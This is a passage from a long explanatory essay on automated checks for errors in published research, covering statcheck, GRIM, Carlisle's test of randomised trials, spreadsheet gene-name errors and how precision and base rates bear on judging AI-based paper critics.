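# Automated error detection in published science and its lessons for AI critics

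## What an automated check does and how to score one

Automated error detection uses software to find mistakes in research papers. Since about 2015, researchers have run such software on thousands of published papers. The early programs applied fixed rules. One, statcheck, recomputes p-values (the figures scientists use to judge whether a result could be due to chance) from other numbers in the same paper. Since late 2024, researchers have also used large language models, which can read a whole paper and explain in ordinary prose what seems wrong with it. An AI critic is a language model, or a system built on one, that reviews someone else's work in this way. It produces a list of flags, each identifying a particular passage, number or image as wrong or suspect. An audit is one or more checks run over many published papers.

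The record of these audits matters more now that AI systems write research papers, because the obvious way to check so many papers is with more AI.

### What peer review checks

Before publishing a paper, a journal normally sends it to two or more researchers in the field, usually unpaid, who read it and advise the editor. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated that each review takes about six hours, a deliberately low figure based on reviewers' own reports. They estimated that reviewers worldwide completed 21.8 million reviews in 2020 and spent 130 million hours on them.

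Reviewers spend most of those hours on the text. They mostly judge whether the method makes sense, because they have no time to reanalyse the data or read the code for mistakes, as Statistics Done Wrong's *Hiding the data* explains. Many never see the data. In interviews for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, most participants who had reviewed papers did not ask authors for data or code unless the conference required it. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, cite growing evidence that reviewers also do not check most study registrations, the public plans that researchers file before they collect data.

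Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into the text of each of three test papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the paper noticed it. The study covers one journal and is nearly two decades old, but it is one of the few experiments in this area with a known right answer.

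The volume of papers has since grown quickly. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, collects the publishers' figures: submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and submissions to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. On one large submission system, the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled in the same dataset, so the number accepted probably stayed about level, but that still means fewer reviews per paper when submissions grow. On arXiv, a public server for papers that may not have been reviewed, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 230,322 submissions from January to August 2026, against 181,595 in the same months of 2025. If journals saw that 26.8% rise with no extra reviewing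 hours, each paper would get about a fifth less reviewing time.

None of these counts separates papers written by AI from the rest. The case against checking AI-produced research by hand rests more on arithmetic. (AI-produced research here means papers whose analysis and text come mostly or wholly from AI systems.) In the 2021 estimate, an accepted paper takes three reviews, or eighteen hours. Reviewing a thousand more accepted papers would take 18,000 hours, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person, and software can produce another thousand far faster than that. Reviewers like those at the BMJ would still miss about two thirds of the major errors.

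Editors can also no longer rely on clumsy writing as a fair sign of weak work. Achim cites evidence that more sophisticated prose goes with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts written with a language model's help, and with a higher chance among those written without one.

One response is to use AI for some of the checking. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) argues that the tools that speed up the writing of papers must also help to evaluate them. Google DeepMind, which builds AI agents, suggests in *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that journals and funders test such agents first on objective tasks such as detecting errors. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) grants that reviewers cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis, but warns that repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence. A model that checks a similar model's claim may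 have the same blind spot. So an AI critic needs to be tested against something other than another model's opinion, and that requires some agreement on what counts as an error.

### What a flag can mean

A flag can point to an inconsistency, a mistaken method or proof, fabricated data, or a disputable judgement. Each requires different evidence to settle.

An inconsistency is two or more reported numbers that cannot all be right. Suppose a paper reports that a trial assigned 101 patients to two groups, 48 to one and 51 to the other. The groups add up to 99, so at least one number is wrong, and any reader can confirm this without the data or any knowledge of medicine. But the reader cannot tell the cause from the paper alone. It might be a typing slip, a muddled spreadsheet or an invented table. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised one of the rule-based checks, filed a complaint with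 a French university, which titled its report an investigation of "allegations of fraud". In *Any research object with a strong and obvious series of inconsistencies* (2019), they replied that they had alleged no fraud and that describing an inconsistency "makes no presumption about the source of that inconsistency". They added that a paper with enough strong inconsistencies may be too inaccurate to trust, whatever the cause.

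A paper can contain a mistaken method or proof even when all its numbers agree. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 2021 paper on graph neural networks, which are models that process networks of linked nodes. The 2021 paper stated a theorem that its method gives different networks different summaries. The proof assumed that two networks with the same summary must have the same end nodes. But the summary pools the nodes' values without recording which node each value came from, so equal summaries show only that the pooled values match. To decide whether a flag like this is correct, someone who knows the mathematics has to follow the argument. The text may contain everything that person needs, but comparing the reported figures can't settle the question.

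An allegation of fabrication is a claim about what people did. The US Department of Health and Human Services' rule on research misconduct (HHS, 2025) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and enough evidence to make the charge more likely true than not. The rule excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". Much of the relevant evidence lies outside the paper, in notebooks, raw files and correspondence. If a researcher claims to have the records but refuses to hand them over, the refusal counts as evidence under the rule. Software that reads only the published article can do little more than give a reason to ask for those records.

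Other judgements are disputable, and competent people differ on them. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, measured how common these are. With a large group of collaborators, they took one claim from each of 100 published studies, gave the original data to at least five independent analysts per claim, and collected 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses reproduced the original effect to within 0.05 standard deviations. About 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The project had already dropped studies whose published results its screeners could not reproduce, so calculation errors probably explain little of the spread. An AI critic that reanalysed datasets could therefore disagree with the original conclusions about a quarter of the time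 and do no worse than a qualified human, so its disagreement would not show that a paper contains an error.

Inconsistency is the only one of the four kinds that can be settled from the paper's own numbers. Audits that count the kinds together produce totals that are hard to interpret. Bianchi and colleagues avoid some of this problem by restricting their checker to "objective mistakes", such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and contradictions between text and table, and by instructing it not to assess experimental design or novelty.

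### Two families of checker

A rule-based check is a program that applies a fixed test and gives the same answer every time. Two examples are Statcheck and GRIM, which tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible for the number of people in the study. A sceptical author can redo such a test with a calculator. Each program looks for only one kind of problem, and works only where its assumptions hold. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) adds that nobody designed these tests for papers written entirely by a language model, including the tables. An invented table will pass any consistency test if its figures agree with one another.

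Checkers built on language models can look for almost anything, including a missing control group or a bad step in a proof. They often work in stages. In Bianchi and colleagues' system, one model lists possible mistakes, and a second removes those it judges unfounded and marks those that could change a paper's results. Such a checker can raise an objection that is fluent and specific but wrong, and a reader may need an hour and some expertise to see that it is wrong.

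Many newer systems combine the two families. Vowels and Cummins's Kurate uses fixed rules to gather a clinical trial's registration, protocol and report, and language models to extract the details that require interpretation. Extraction introduces its own errors, and even a flawless rule gives a wrong flag when applied to a misread number. On published trial results, Kurate's values matched expert labels for 21 of 22 p-values but only 19 of 30 confidence intervals (the ranges that express a result's uncertainty). Vowels and Cummins attribute part of the shortfall to the test set, where many passages contain several numbers and no single right answer.

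### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall and precision measure how well a checker works. Recall is the share of all real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A false flag is a flag on something that is correct. The BMJ reviewers had a recall of about 29% on the errors planted in the first test paper. Their precision is unknown because the trial did not count their false flags.

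Work on AI critics has the same gap. Researchers usually measure recall by planting errors in papers, because they then know what there is to find. Litvak (2026) points out in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that this method doesn't measure precision. The original papers also contain errors that nobody has listed, so a flag that matches no planted error may be a false alarm or a real error, and only an expert who examines it can tell. Recall on planted errors may also differ from recall on natural ones, because nobody knows how errors in real papers are distributed across types.

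Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of papers that contain the kind of error sought. A hypothetical checker gives each paper at most one flag. It flags 90% of papers that have a major error and wrongly flags 10% of papers that have none. If 60 of 1,000 papers have a major error, the checker correctly flags 54 of them and wrongly flags 94 of the other 940. Its precision is 54 out of 148, or about 36%. If 600 of the 1,000 papers have a major error, it produces 540 correct flags and 40 false ones, a precision of about 93%.

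| | 60 faulty papers in 1,000 | 600 faulty papers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 54 | 540 |
| False flags | 94 | 40 |
| Precision | 36% | 93% |
| Faulty papers without a flag | 6 | 60 |
| Share of unflagged papers that are faulty | 0.7% | 14% |

Nothing about the checker changed between the columns. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound papers that the checker wrongly flags, then

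precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When errors are rare, most papers are sound, so even a small *f* produces many false flags. To reach 90% precision on the first set of papers with the same recall, the checker could wrongly flag only 6 of the 940 sound papers, which means cutting *f* from 10% to about 0.6%. Raising recall would hardly help, because a checker that caught all 60 faulty papers but still wrongly flagged 94 sound ones would have a precision of 39%.

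The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. In the mostly sound collection, a paper without a flag is almost certainly free of major error. In the mostly faulty one, about one unflagged paper in seven has a major error. So if AI-produced papers contain more errors than human ones, an AI critic will look more precise on them without being any better at detecting errors, and the absence of a flag will be weaker evidence that a paper is sound. If AI systems later learn to write sounder papers, the critic's precision will fall again. All this generously assumes that *r* and *f* stay fixed from one collection to the next, though papers from a different source are likely to contain different mistakes.

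The base rate also depends on how error is defined. When Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Counting only mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader, the share was between 24% and 36%, depending on the venue. These are shares of papers with flags, so false flags inflate them and missed errors deflate them. The team also had people examine 316 flags, and 263 were real mistakes, a precision of 83%. But that figure includes mistakes as minor as a wrong cross-reference, and the flags came from 60 papers in which the checker had already marked something as potentially serious. Precision is lower for serious mistakes. The checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as serious and the human reviewers agreed about 62, so precision is at most 82%, and any false flags marked serious would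 lower it further. A journal editor could not use either figure to determine how often the same checker would be right about a serious error in a psychology paper. That would require drawing a sample of psychology papers, deciding what counts as serious, and examining the flags.

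## Recomputing reported statistics: statcheck, GRIM and similar tests

Researchers have done much of that work for statcheck and have argued over the results since 2016. Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote the program to check one kind of expression in psychology papers, such as "t(28) = 1.98, p = .04". The t-value measures how large a difference is relative to the scatter in the data. The 28 is the test's degrees of freedom, which depends mainly on how many people took part. Anyone can calculate what the p-value should be from those two numbers.

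### From a printed result to a flag

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how statcheck works. The program first converts the paper to plain text. This can go wrong with PDF files because some publishers insert signs such as "<" or "=" as images, which are lost in the conversion. The program then searches for results of a few common tests, written exactly as the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes. It recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, and marks an inconsistency if the reported p-value doesn't match. If the mismatch moves the result across .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the program also marks a decision error.

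For t(28) = 1.98, the recomputed p-value is about .058, but the reported value is .04. Rounding can't explain the difference. The t-value could be rounded from anything between 1.975 and 1.985, which allows p-values from about .057 to .058, while the reported .04 could be rounded from anything between .035 and .045. These ranges don't overlap, so the result is inconsistent. It is also a decision error, because the recomputed p-value is no longer significant at the .05 level.

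The allowance for rounding matters when authors report few decimals. Statcheck accepts t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, even though a t-value of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, because the true t-value could be 2.05. That value rounds to 2.0 or 2.1, depending on the rounding rule, and gives a p-value just under .05.

Statcheck also allows for one-sided tests. An ordinary, two-sided p-value counts chance results in either direction, while a one-sided p-value counts only those in the direction the researchers predicted, and is half as large if the effect went that way. Statcheck accepts a result if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article and halving the recomputed p-value would remove the mismatch. The example above would fail even if the article used one of those terms, because halving .058 gives .029, not .04.

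The error may be in a number other than the p-value. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, next to p < .001. Statcheck marks this as a decision error, even though the p-value is right and the conclusion still holds.

The rule can also pass a result that a careful reader would question. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, describes a paper that reports a significant difference with t(99) = 1.95 and p = .05. The recomputed value is .054, which rounds to .05, so statcheck does not flag the result. But .054 is above the threshold, so the claim of significance is wrong.

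### The audit of eight psychology journals

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles that eight journals published between 1985 and 2013, using only web versions to avoid the trouble with PDFs. The program extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of the articles. Of these p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were decision errors. The median article with readable results had 11 of them, so even fairly rare errors affected many articles. Of the 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one decision error.

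Counting the papers that contain at least one inconsistency penalises those that report many tests. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but one of the lowest rates per article, with an average of 9.0% of an article's p-values inconsistent. Its articles contained more tests, and ranking journals by the first figure would mostly rank them by the length of their results sections.

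Only about one inconsistency in seven was a decision error, and many of the rest were trivial. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* gives examples from a smaller audit. Statcheck extracted 36 Q-test results from these reviews of social research and marked 12 as inconsistent, none of them a decision error. Most of the 12 seemed to come from incorrect rounding (.411 for .410), probable typing slips (.37 for .47), or p = .000, which APA style forbids because a p-value can't be exactly zero.

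The decision errors are more worrying because they favour significant results. In the eight journals, 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant were decision errors, against 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Researchers may round p-values down on purpose, or they may check a result less carefully when it is the one they hoped for. Slips may also happen equally in both directions, with journals preferring to publish the ones that produce a significant result. Statcheck can't separate these explanations. Nuijten and colleagues expected decision errors to become more common over the years if questionable research practices were spreading, but they found that the rates were stable or fell slightly.

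Even a reporting error that looks harmless can distort a later meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Meta-analysts often calculate the size of an effect from the printed test statistic, so a misplaced decimal point there carries over into the pooled result. Nuijten and Polanin (2020) therefore present statcheck as a tool for people who conduct meta-analyses.

### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

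How many of these flags were right? Nuijten and colleagues tested the program on 49 articles that Jelte Wicherts and two co-workers had already checked by hand. Without the allowance for one-sided tests, statcheck flagged 70 results as inconsistent. The hand coders agreed on 36 of them. The appendix to Nuijten and colleagues lists the causes of the other 34:

| Cause | Flags |
|---|---|
| P-value corrected for a violated assumption of the test | 11 |
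| One-sided test | 9 |
| Paper reported p = .000 | 7 |
| Hand coders never checked the result | 7 |

Excluding seven results that nobody had checked, 36 of 63 flags were right, a precision of 57%. Switching on the allowance for one-sided tests removed the flags on eight of the nine such tests, but also on six real inconsistencies. Precision rose to 30 of 49, or 61%. It would be 76% if p = .000 counted as an error, which is defensible but a matter of style.

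The program did better on decision errors, which matter most. With the allowance on, it flagged eight of the ten that the hand coders found, and no others. Eight flags are too few to establish its precision.

Nuijten and colleagues concluded that statcheck slightly overestimates how common inconsistencies are, and advised against using it "blindly to point out mistakes in a single article". In a separate project in 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a co-author of the audit, nonetheless posted statcheck's reports on thousands of articles to PubPeer, a public website for commenting on papers. The executive board of the German Psychological Society objected that nobody knew the program's error rates and that false flags could damage reputations. It asked researchers to stop using statcheck in articles and in public postings. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive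 Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that they had measured the error rates and published the program's shortcomings. They added that no diagnostic tool is 100% accurate, and that no bug found so far had noticeably changed their estimates.

Thomas Schmidt made the most detailed criticism of statcheck, in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). His main point is that statcheck can flag correctly reported p-values that have been adjusted for multiple tests. A researcher who runs many tests can expect some to come out significant by chance. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Suppose a researcher runs three tests and one gives t(28) = 2.90, with a p-value of about .007. The researcher correctly reports the adjusted value, .02, but statcheck flags it because it doesn't match the p-value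 recomputed from the t statistic.

The developers had looked into this in 2015 and thought it unimportant, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni". That search was too narrow. In their follow-up study, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they conceded that corrections are more common than they had estimated, but maintained that corrections do not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology. They also reported an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. Nuijten (2018) repeated this figure for a general audience in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*.

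Schmidt's reply in the comments under Nuijten's post starts from the developers' own counts: 29 correct flags, 19 false flags, 5 missed inconsistencies and 632 correct results that the program did not flag. Readers could form quite different impressions of the program's accuracy from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 661 of 685 results classified correctly | 96% |
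| Recall on results the program reads | 29 of 34 inconsistencies flagged | 85% |
| Precision | 29 of 48 flags correct | 60% |
| Accuracy of a program that never flags anything | 651 of 685 results classified correctly | 95% |

Both sides calculated correctly, but accuracy is the wrong measure here. Only 5% of the results were inconsistent, so a program that flagged nothing would be almost as accurate as statcheck. For someone whose paper has been flagged, the relevant figure is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and four flags in ten were false. Statcheck wrongly flagged only 3% of the correct results, but because the base rate of inconsistencies was low, there were nineteen correct results for every inconsistent one.

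Schmidt's objection applies less to the audit's headline figures. In the 49 hand-checked articles, the coders found at least one inconsistency in 46.9% and at least one decision error in 14.3%. Statcheck's figures were 48.8% and 11.6% for the 43 articles in which it could read any statistics. False flags and missed errors roughly cancelled out. The estimates that half of papers contain an inconsistency and one in eight contains a decision error therefore look about right for psychology, even though any single flag is far from certain to be correct.

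### What statcheck never reads

All the figures in the table above exclude the results that statcheck skipped. Nuijten and colleagues put statcheck's coverage at 67.5% by dividing the 775 results it extracted by the 1,148 the hand coders had collected. But 63 of those 775 were not among the coders' results, and many of the 63 were in footnotes. Statcheck extracted 712 of the coders' 1,148 results, or 62%, which fits the "roughly 60%" that Nuijten gave in 2018.

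The largest group of results that statcheck did not read (201) had another number, often a measure of effect size or error, between the test statistic and the p-value. Another 150 were in tables. Coverage also varies with how a field reports its results. Statcheck found readable results in 85.1% of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* but in only 24.1% of the psychology articles from the publisher PLOS.

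A checker's recall over a whole paper is roughly its coverage multiplied by its recall on what it reads. Schmidt estimated this at 52%, assuming that errors are as common in the results statcheck doesn't read as in those it does. In the hand-checked articles, coders found 49 inconsistencies. Of these, 13 were in results that statcheck never read, and it missed six more because of its allowance for one-sided tests, so it caught 30, or 61%. On either figure, a paper that passes without a flag is weaker evidence of correct statistics than 85% recall would suggest.

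Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, criticised the program's coverage more harshly. He tested it on 187 short invented results. It ignored those with a semicolon instead of a comma, with square brackets, with the degrees of freedom outside the brackets, or with a stray second space. Nuijten likens statcheck to a spellchecker, but a typing slip in the wrong place makes it miss the result altogether. Böschen also found that statcheck mistakes many unfamiliar statistics for chi-square. For example, it treats R², a measure of how well a model fits the data, as chi-square and computes a meaningless p-value from it.

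These tests show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Böschen made up the results, and one batch ran through the alphabet from A(12) = .3 to z(12) = .3, results of a kind few real papers contain. He also wrote a competing program, which detected all 187. Evidence from real papers is less damaging to statcheck. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) examined statcheck's output by hand and attributed two false flags to statcheck misreading another test as chi-square and three to Bonferroni corrections. In the seven papers that measured the same people more than once or compared matched people, statcheck handled those tests correctly.

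Böschen's conclusion that nobody should use statcheck, even on a single manuscript, goes further than this evidence supports. A program that catches three in five inconsistencies within seconds is useful to an author who then checks each flag. His case against journals using it is stronger. Two psychology journals made statcheck part of peer review, and Nuijten and Wicherts, in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, link that step to fewer inconsistencies. But some papers may pass only because the program can't read their results. Statcheck partly addresses this by reporting the share of a paper's detected p-values that belong to a fully readable result, so a user can see roughly how much the program skipped.

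### Means that whole numbers cannot produce

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which needs even less information than statcheck. It relies on the data being whole numbers. Suppose 25 people rate their mood from 1 to 7 and a paper gives the average as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 86/25 = 3.44 and 87/25 = 3.48, so no total gives 3.47. Either the average or the number of people is wrong, or the paper has left something out.

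With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur (.00, .04, .08 and so on), so an average mistyped at random has about a 75% chance of failing the test. With 75 people the chance is only 25%, although a paper with six random averages would still fail on at least one of them 82% of the time. At 100 people every two-decimal ending is possible and the test can no longer detect anything. In general, if *N* people each answer *L* questions that the researchers average together, and the paper reports *D* decimals, GRIM works only when

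*N* × *L* < 10<sup>*D*</sup>.

A third decimal place would extend the limit to 1,000. Percentages reported to one decimal place already have that limit, because 42.7% is 0.427.

The condition on *L* is a common source of error. If the mood score were the average of three questions, the 25 people would have given 75 answers, and an average of 3.47 would be possible because a total of 260 gives 260/75 = 3.47. Missing answers cause similar errors, because they change the number to divide by. GRIM also requires whole-number data, and ages meet this requirement only if the researchers recorded them in completed years.

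Brown and Heathers applied the GRIM test to 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They set aside 189, mostly because the samples were too large or the data unsuitable. Of the remaining 71, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and they judged 16 of those to have substantial problems. They then requested the data for the 21 more serious cases. For nine of these, they received the data or enough information to settle the matter, and all nine papers contained at least one genuine reporting error. Three needed extensive corrections.

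The causes were mundane. One team had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula, which put one group's average into the calculation for the next. Several papers misstated how many people took part. In another, software rounded 1.2849 to 1.285 and the authors then rounded that to 1.29. Nine out of nine is an impressive record, but it applies to whole papers rather than single flags, and authors with something to hide were probably less likely to send data. Brown and Heathers also mistook a score built from several questions for a single question in one of the papers, and so flagged averages that were fine.

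GRIMMER, by Jordan Anaya, extends GRIM to standard deviations, which measure how spread out the data are. SPRITE, a related method, searches for sets of raw scores that could produce a reported average and standard deviation. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding anomalies in psychology, notes that none of the three was designed to detect fabrication and that an impossible average most likely results from carelessness.

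The tests are most informative on papers that report many averages from small groups. *Statistical heartburn* applied GRIM and GRIMMER to four articles about pizza from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, where almost every average and standard deviation came from fewer than 100 people and had two decimals. The check allowed rounding in either direction, so an average of 0.125 could appear as 0.12 or 0.13. This misses a few errors, but the errors it does find can't be explained by the choice to round up or down.

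### Ratios in abstracts and gene names in spreadsheets

The same approach works wherever a paper reports a number that can be computed from other numbers in the paper. Medical papers often report a ratio, such as how much higher the odds of a disease are in one group than in another, with a 95% confidence interval. Under the usual method, the interval is symmetric around the ratio on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio should equal the square root of the lower limit times the upper limit. A ratio of 1.80 with an interval from 1.20 to 2.70 passes, since √(1.20 × 2.70) = 1.80. If someone mistypes the upper limit as 3.70, the square root becomes 2.11, which doesn't match the reported ratio. The interval also determines the p-value, which is about .005 for the correct interval.

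Abstracts commonly report both the ratio and its confidence interval, so a program can check them without the full paper. Georgescu and Wren audited published abstracts this way. The check has a weakness similar to statcheck's trouble with corrected p-values. Some legitimate methods produce intervals that are not symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and a program that assumes symmetry will wrongly flag them.

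The spreadsheet audits looked for a simpler fault, Excel's conversion of some gene names into dates, such as MARCH1 into 1 March. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* describes a program that screened 35,175 Excel files attached to articles in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. The research team opened every file the program flagged, rejecting ten cases and confirming errors in 987 files, so the program's precision was about 99%. The errors affected 704 of the 3,597 articles that came with gene lists, or 19.6%.

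In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) scanned articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. They saw no decline after the 2016 report publicised the problem. Unlike the earlier audit's program, theirs could recognise gene names that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, its internal code for dates, so the rise from 19.6% is not good evidence that scientists became more careless. The earlier audit's 99% precision did not measure how many errors it missed. *Gene Updater*, by the developers of a correction tool, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names in a small sample from June 2022.

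*Gene Updater* also shows why finding an error is sometimes easier than fixing it. A date in a list of genes is obviously wrong, but "Mar-01" could originally have been either MARCH1 or MARC1, which are different genes, and only a description elsewhere in the file can show which one it was. The tool could repair 78.6% of the affected files. The 30.9% is not a share of unreliable papers, because a corrupted name in an attached file can mislead whoever reuses the list without affecting the article's own conclusions.

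### The time it takes to settle a flag

Each of these programs applies a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and a reader can repeat the calculation in about a minute. This is the main advantage of a narrow check, even when the flag is false. Deciding whether the paper is at fault can take longer, because the explanation may be a correction mentioned pages earlier, but the reader knows what to look for. In the hand-checked articles, every false statcheck flag came from a one-sided test, a corrected p-value or the program's strictness about p = .000.

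A checker that follows a stated rule is also easier to check. Schmidt could trace false flags to corrected p-values because the program's steps were public, and Böschen could find what it missed by feeding it one line at a time. But when an AI critic wrongly objects to a study's "inadequate control group", that mistake may reveal little about its next one.

Böschen suggests that language models could overcome statcheck's strict format requirements, though he doubts that they can replace a knowledgeable reader. A model could extract a test result from a table or an oddly punctuated sentence and leave the arithmetic to a fixed rule. More results could then be checked, but the model would misread some numbers, the kind of error Vowels and Cummins found in Kurate. These misreadings would do little harm if each flag showed the extracted numbers and their location, because the reader could compare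 them with the page before redoing the calculation.

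## Screening for signs of fabricated data and images

GRIM flags an average when no set of whole numbers of the reported sample size could produce it. Other checks flag results that are possible but would be unusual in an honest and competent study, such as patient groups that match too closely or two photographs that have an identical corner. Redoing the calculation can't confirm that such a flag reflects a problem with the study, because it only shows how unusual the result is.

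### Carlisle's test of randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so at the start the groups should differ in age, weight and other characteristics by about as much as chance would produce. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, devised a test that checks this using the table of baseline characteristics that most trial papers include. Invented data may make the groups too alike, and a fault in the randomisation may make them too different.

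Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, set out the steps. For each variable, the program calculates a p-value for the difference between the groups from the printed averages, standard deviations and group sizes. It does this in two or three ways and keeps the value closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious. It then converts each variable's p-value into a z-score, a position on the standard bell curve, and combines the *k* scores for the trial:

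*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ) / √*k*.

Finally, it converts *Z* back into a single p-value for the whole trial. Across many properly randomised trials, these p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below .05 and 5% above .95.

Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 people with average ages of 54.2 and 54.3, and a standard deviation of 10 years in each group. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 2 years, so chance would produce a gap larger than 0.1 years about 96% of the time. One match this close isn't suspicious. But if ten unrelated variables all matched as closely, each 96% probability would convert to a z-score of 1.75, and the ten would combine to a score of 5.5. Chance would produce a combined score at least that high in about one in 65 million trials.

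Carlisle first used the approach in 2012 on trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, and the investigation that followed led journals to retract 172 of Fujii's papers. *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) reports his later screening of 5,087 trials that eight journals published between 2000 and 2015. He expected 10% of trials to have a p-value within .05 of 0 or 1, but found such values in 15.2% of the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% of the 72 retracted ones.

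He also tried a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000. It picked out 82 of the unretracted trials, where chance alone would produce about one, but only eight of the 72 retracted trials, seven of which were Fujii's. Journals also retract trials for reasons that a baseline table can't reveal, such as inadequate ethical approval, but the strict test still seems to miss most bad trials.

### The Mediterranean diet trial

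The *New England Journal of Medicine* followed up Carlisle's flags on 11 of its 934 trials. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, gave the outcomes in CBS News' *Why a major study on the Mediterranean diet was retracted*. Carlisle was wrong about five trials. Five others contained terminology errors, which the journal corrected. Drazen saw no sign of fraud in any of them. Six of the 11 flags therefore led to a real fault, but only one was serious enough for a retraction.

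That one was in PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of about 7,400 people at high risk of heart disease. Its 2013 paper reported that people on a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil had 30% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than people on a low-fat diet. After seeing Carlisle's analysis, the lead author, Miguel Ángel Martínez González, audited the trial. KAZU's *Errors Trigger Retraction Of Study On Mediterranean Diet's Heart Benefits* (2018) reports that he found couples who joined together had been given the same diet, and that an investigator at one of the 11 sites had put an entire village on one diet without telling the other researchers. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so assigning them as a block can make the groups differ more than they would by chance.

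KAZU puts the share of participants who were not properly randomised at about 14%, and *What does the PREDIMED trial retraction and reboot mean* (2018) puts it at 21%. In June 2018 the journal retracted the PREDIMED paper and published a corrected version the same day. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out these people, but the new version no longer claims that the diet caused the benefit.

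### Innocent reasons for a flag

One common cause is confusing the standard deviation with the standard error. In the example above, the standard deviation of 10 years describes how much individual patients' ages vary. The standard error of each group's average age is 10/√50, or about 1.4 years. If a paper reports 1.4 as the standard deviation, the program will treat the patients as almost identical in age. An ordinary gap of two years between the groups will then look like seven standard errors, which is practically impossible by chance. The opposite mistake makes the groups look too alike.

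Klang and Olsson estimated how often this might happen in 568 trials indexed in PubMed in February 2022. The test flagged 149 of them (26.2%) because their results fell within .05 of 0 or 1. For 32 of the 149, assuming that the authors had confused the two measures removed the flag. Even if every trial had been sound, chance would have put about 57 in this range, so roughly a third of the 149 flags are probably false for that reason alone.

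Correlated variables are harder to deal with. Dividing by √*k* is correct only if the variables are independent, and in people they usually aren't. If chance puts heavier patients in one group, that group will probably also have larger waists and higher blood pressure, and the test will count one accident three times. Klang and Olsson repeated the analysis under different assumptions about how strongly all the variables in a trial were correlated:

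| Assumed correlation | Groups too alike | Groups too different | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| *Expected by chance* | *5%* | *5%* | *10%* |

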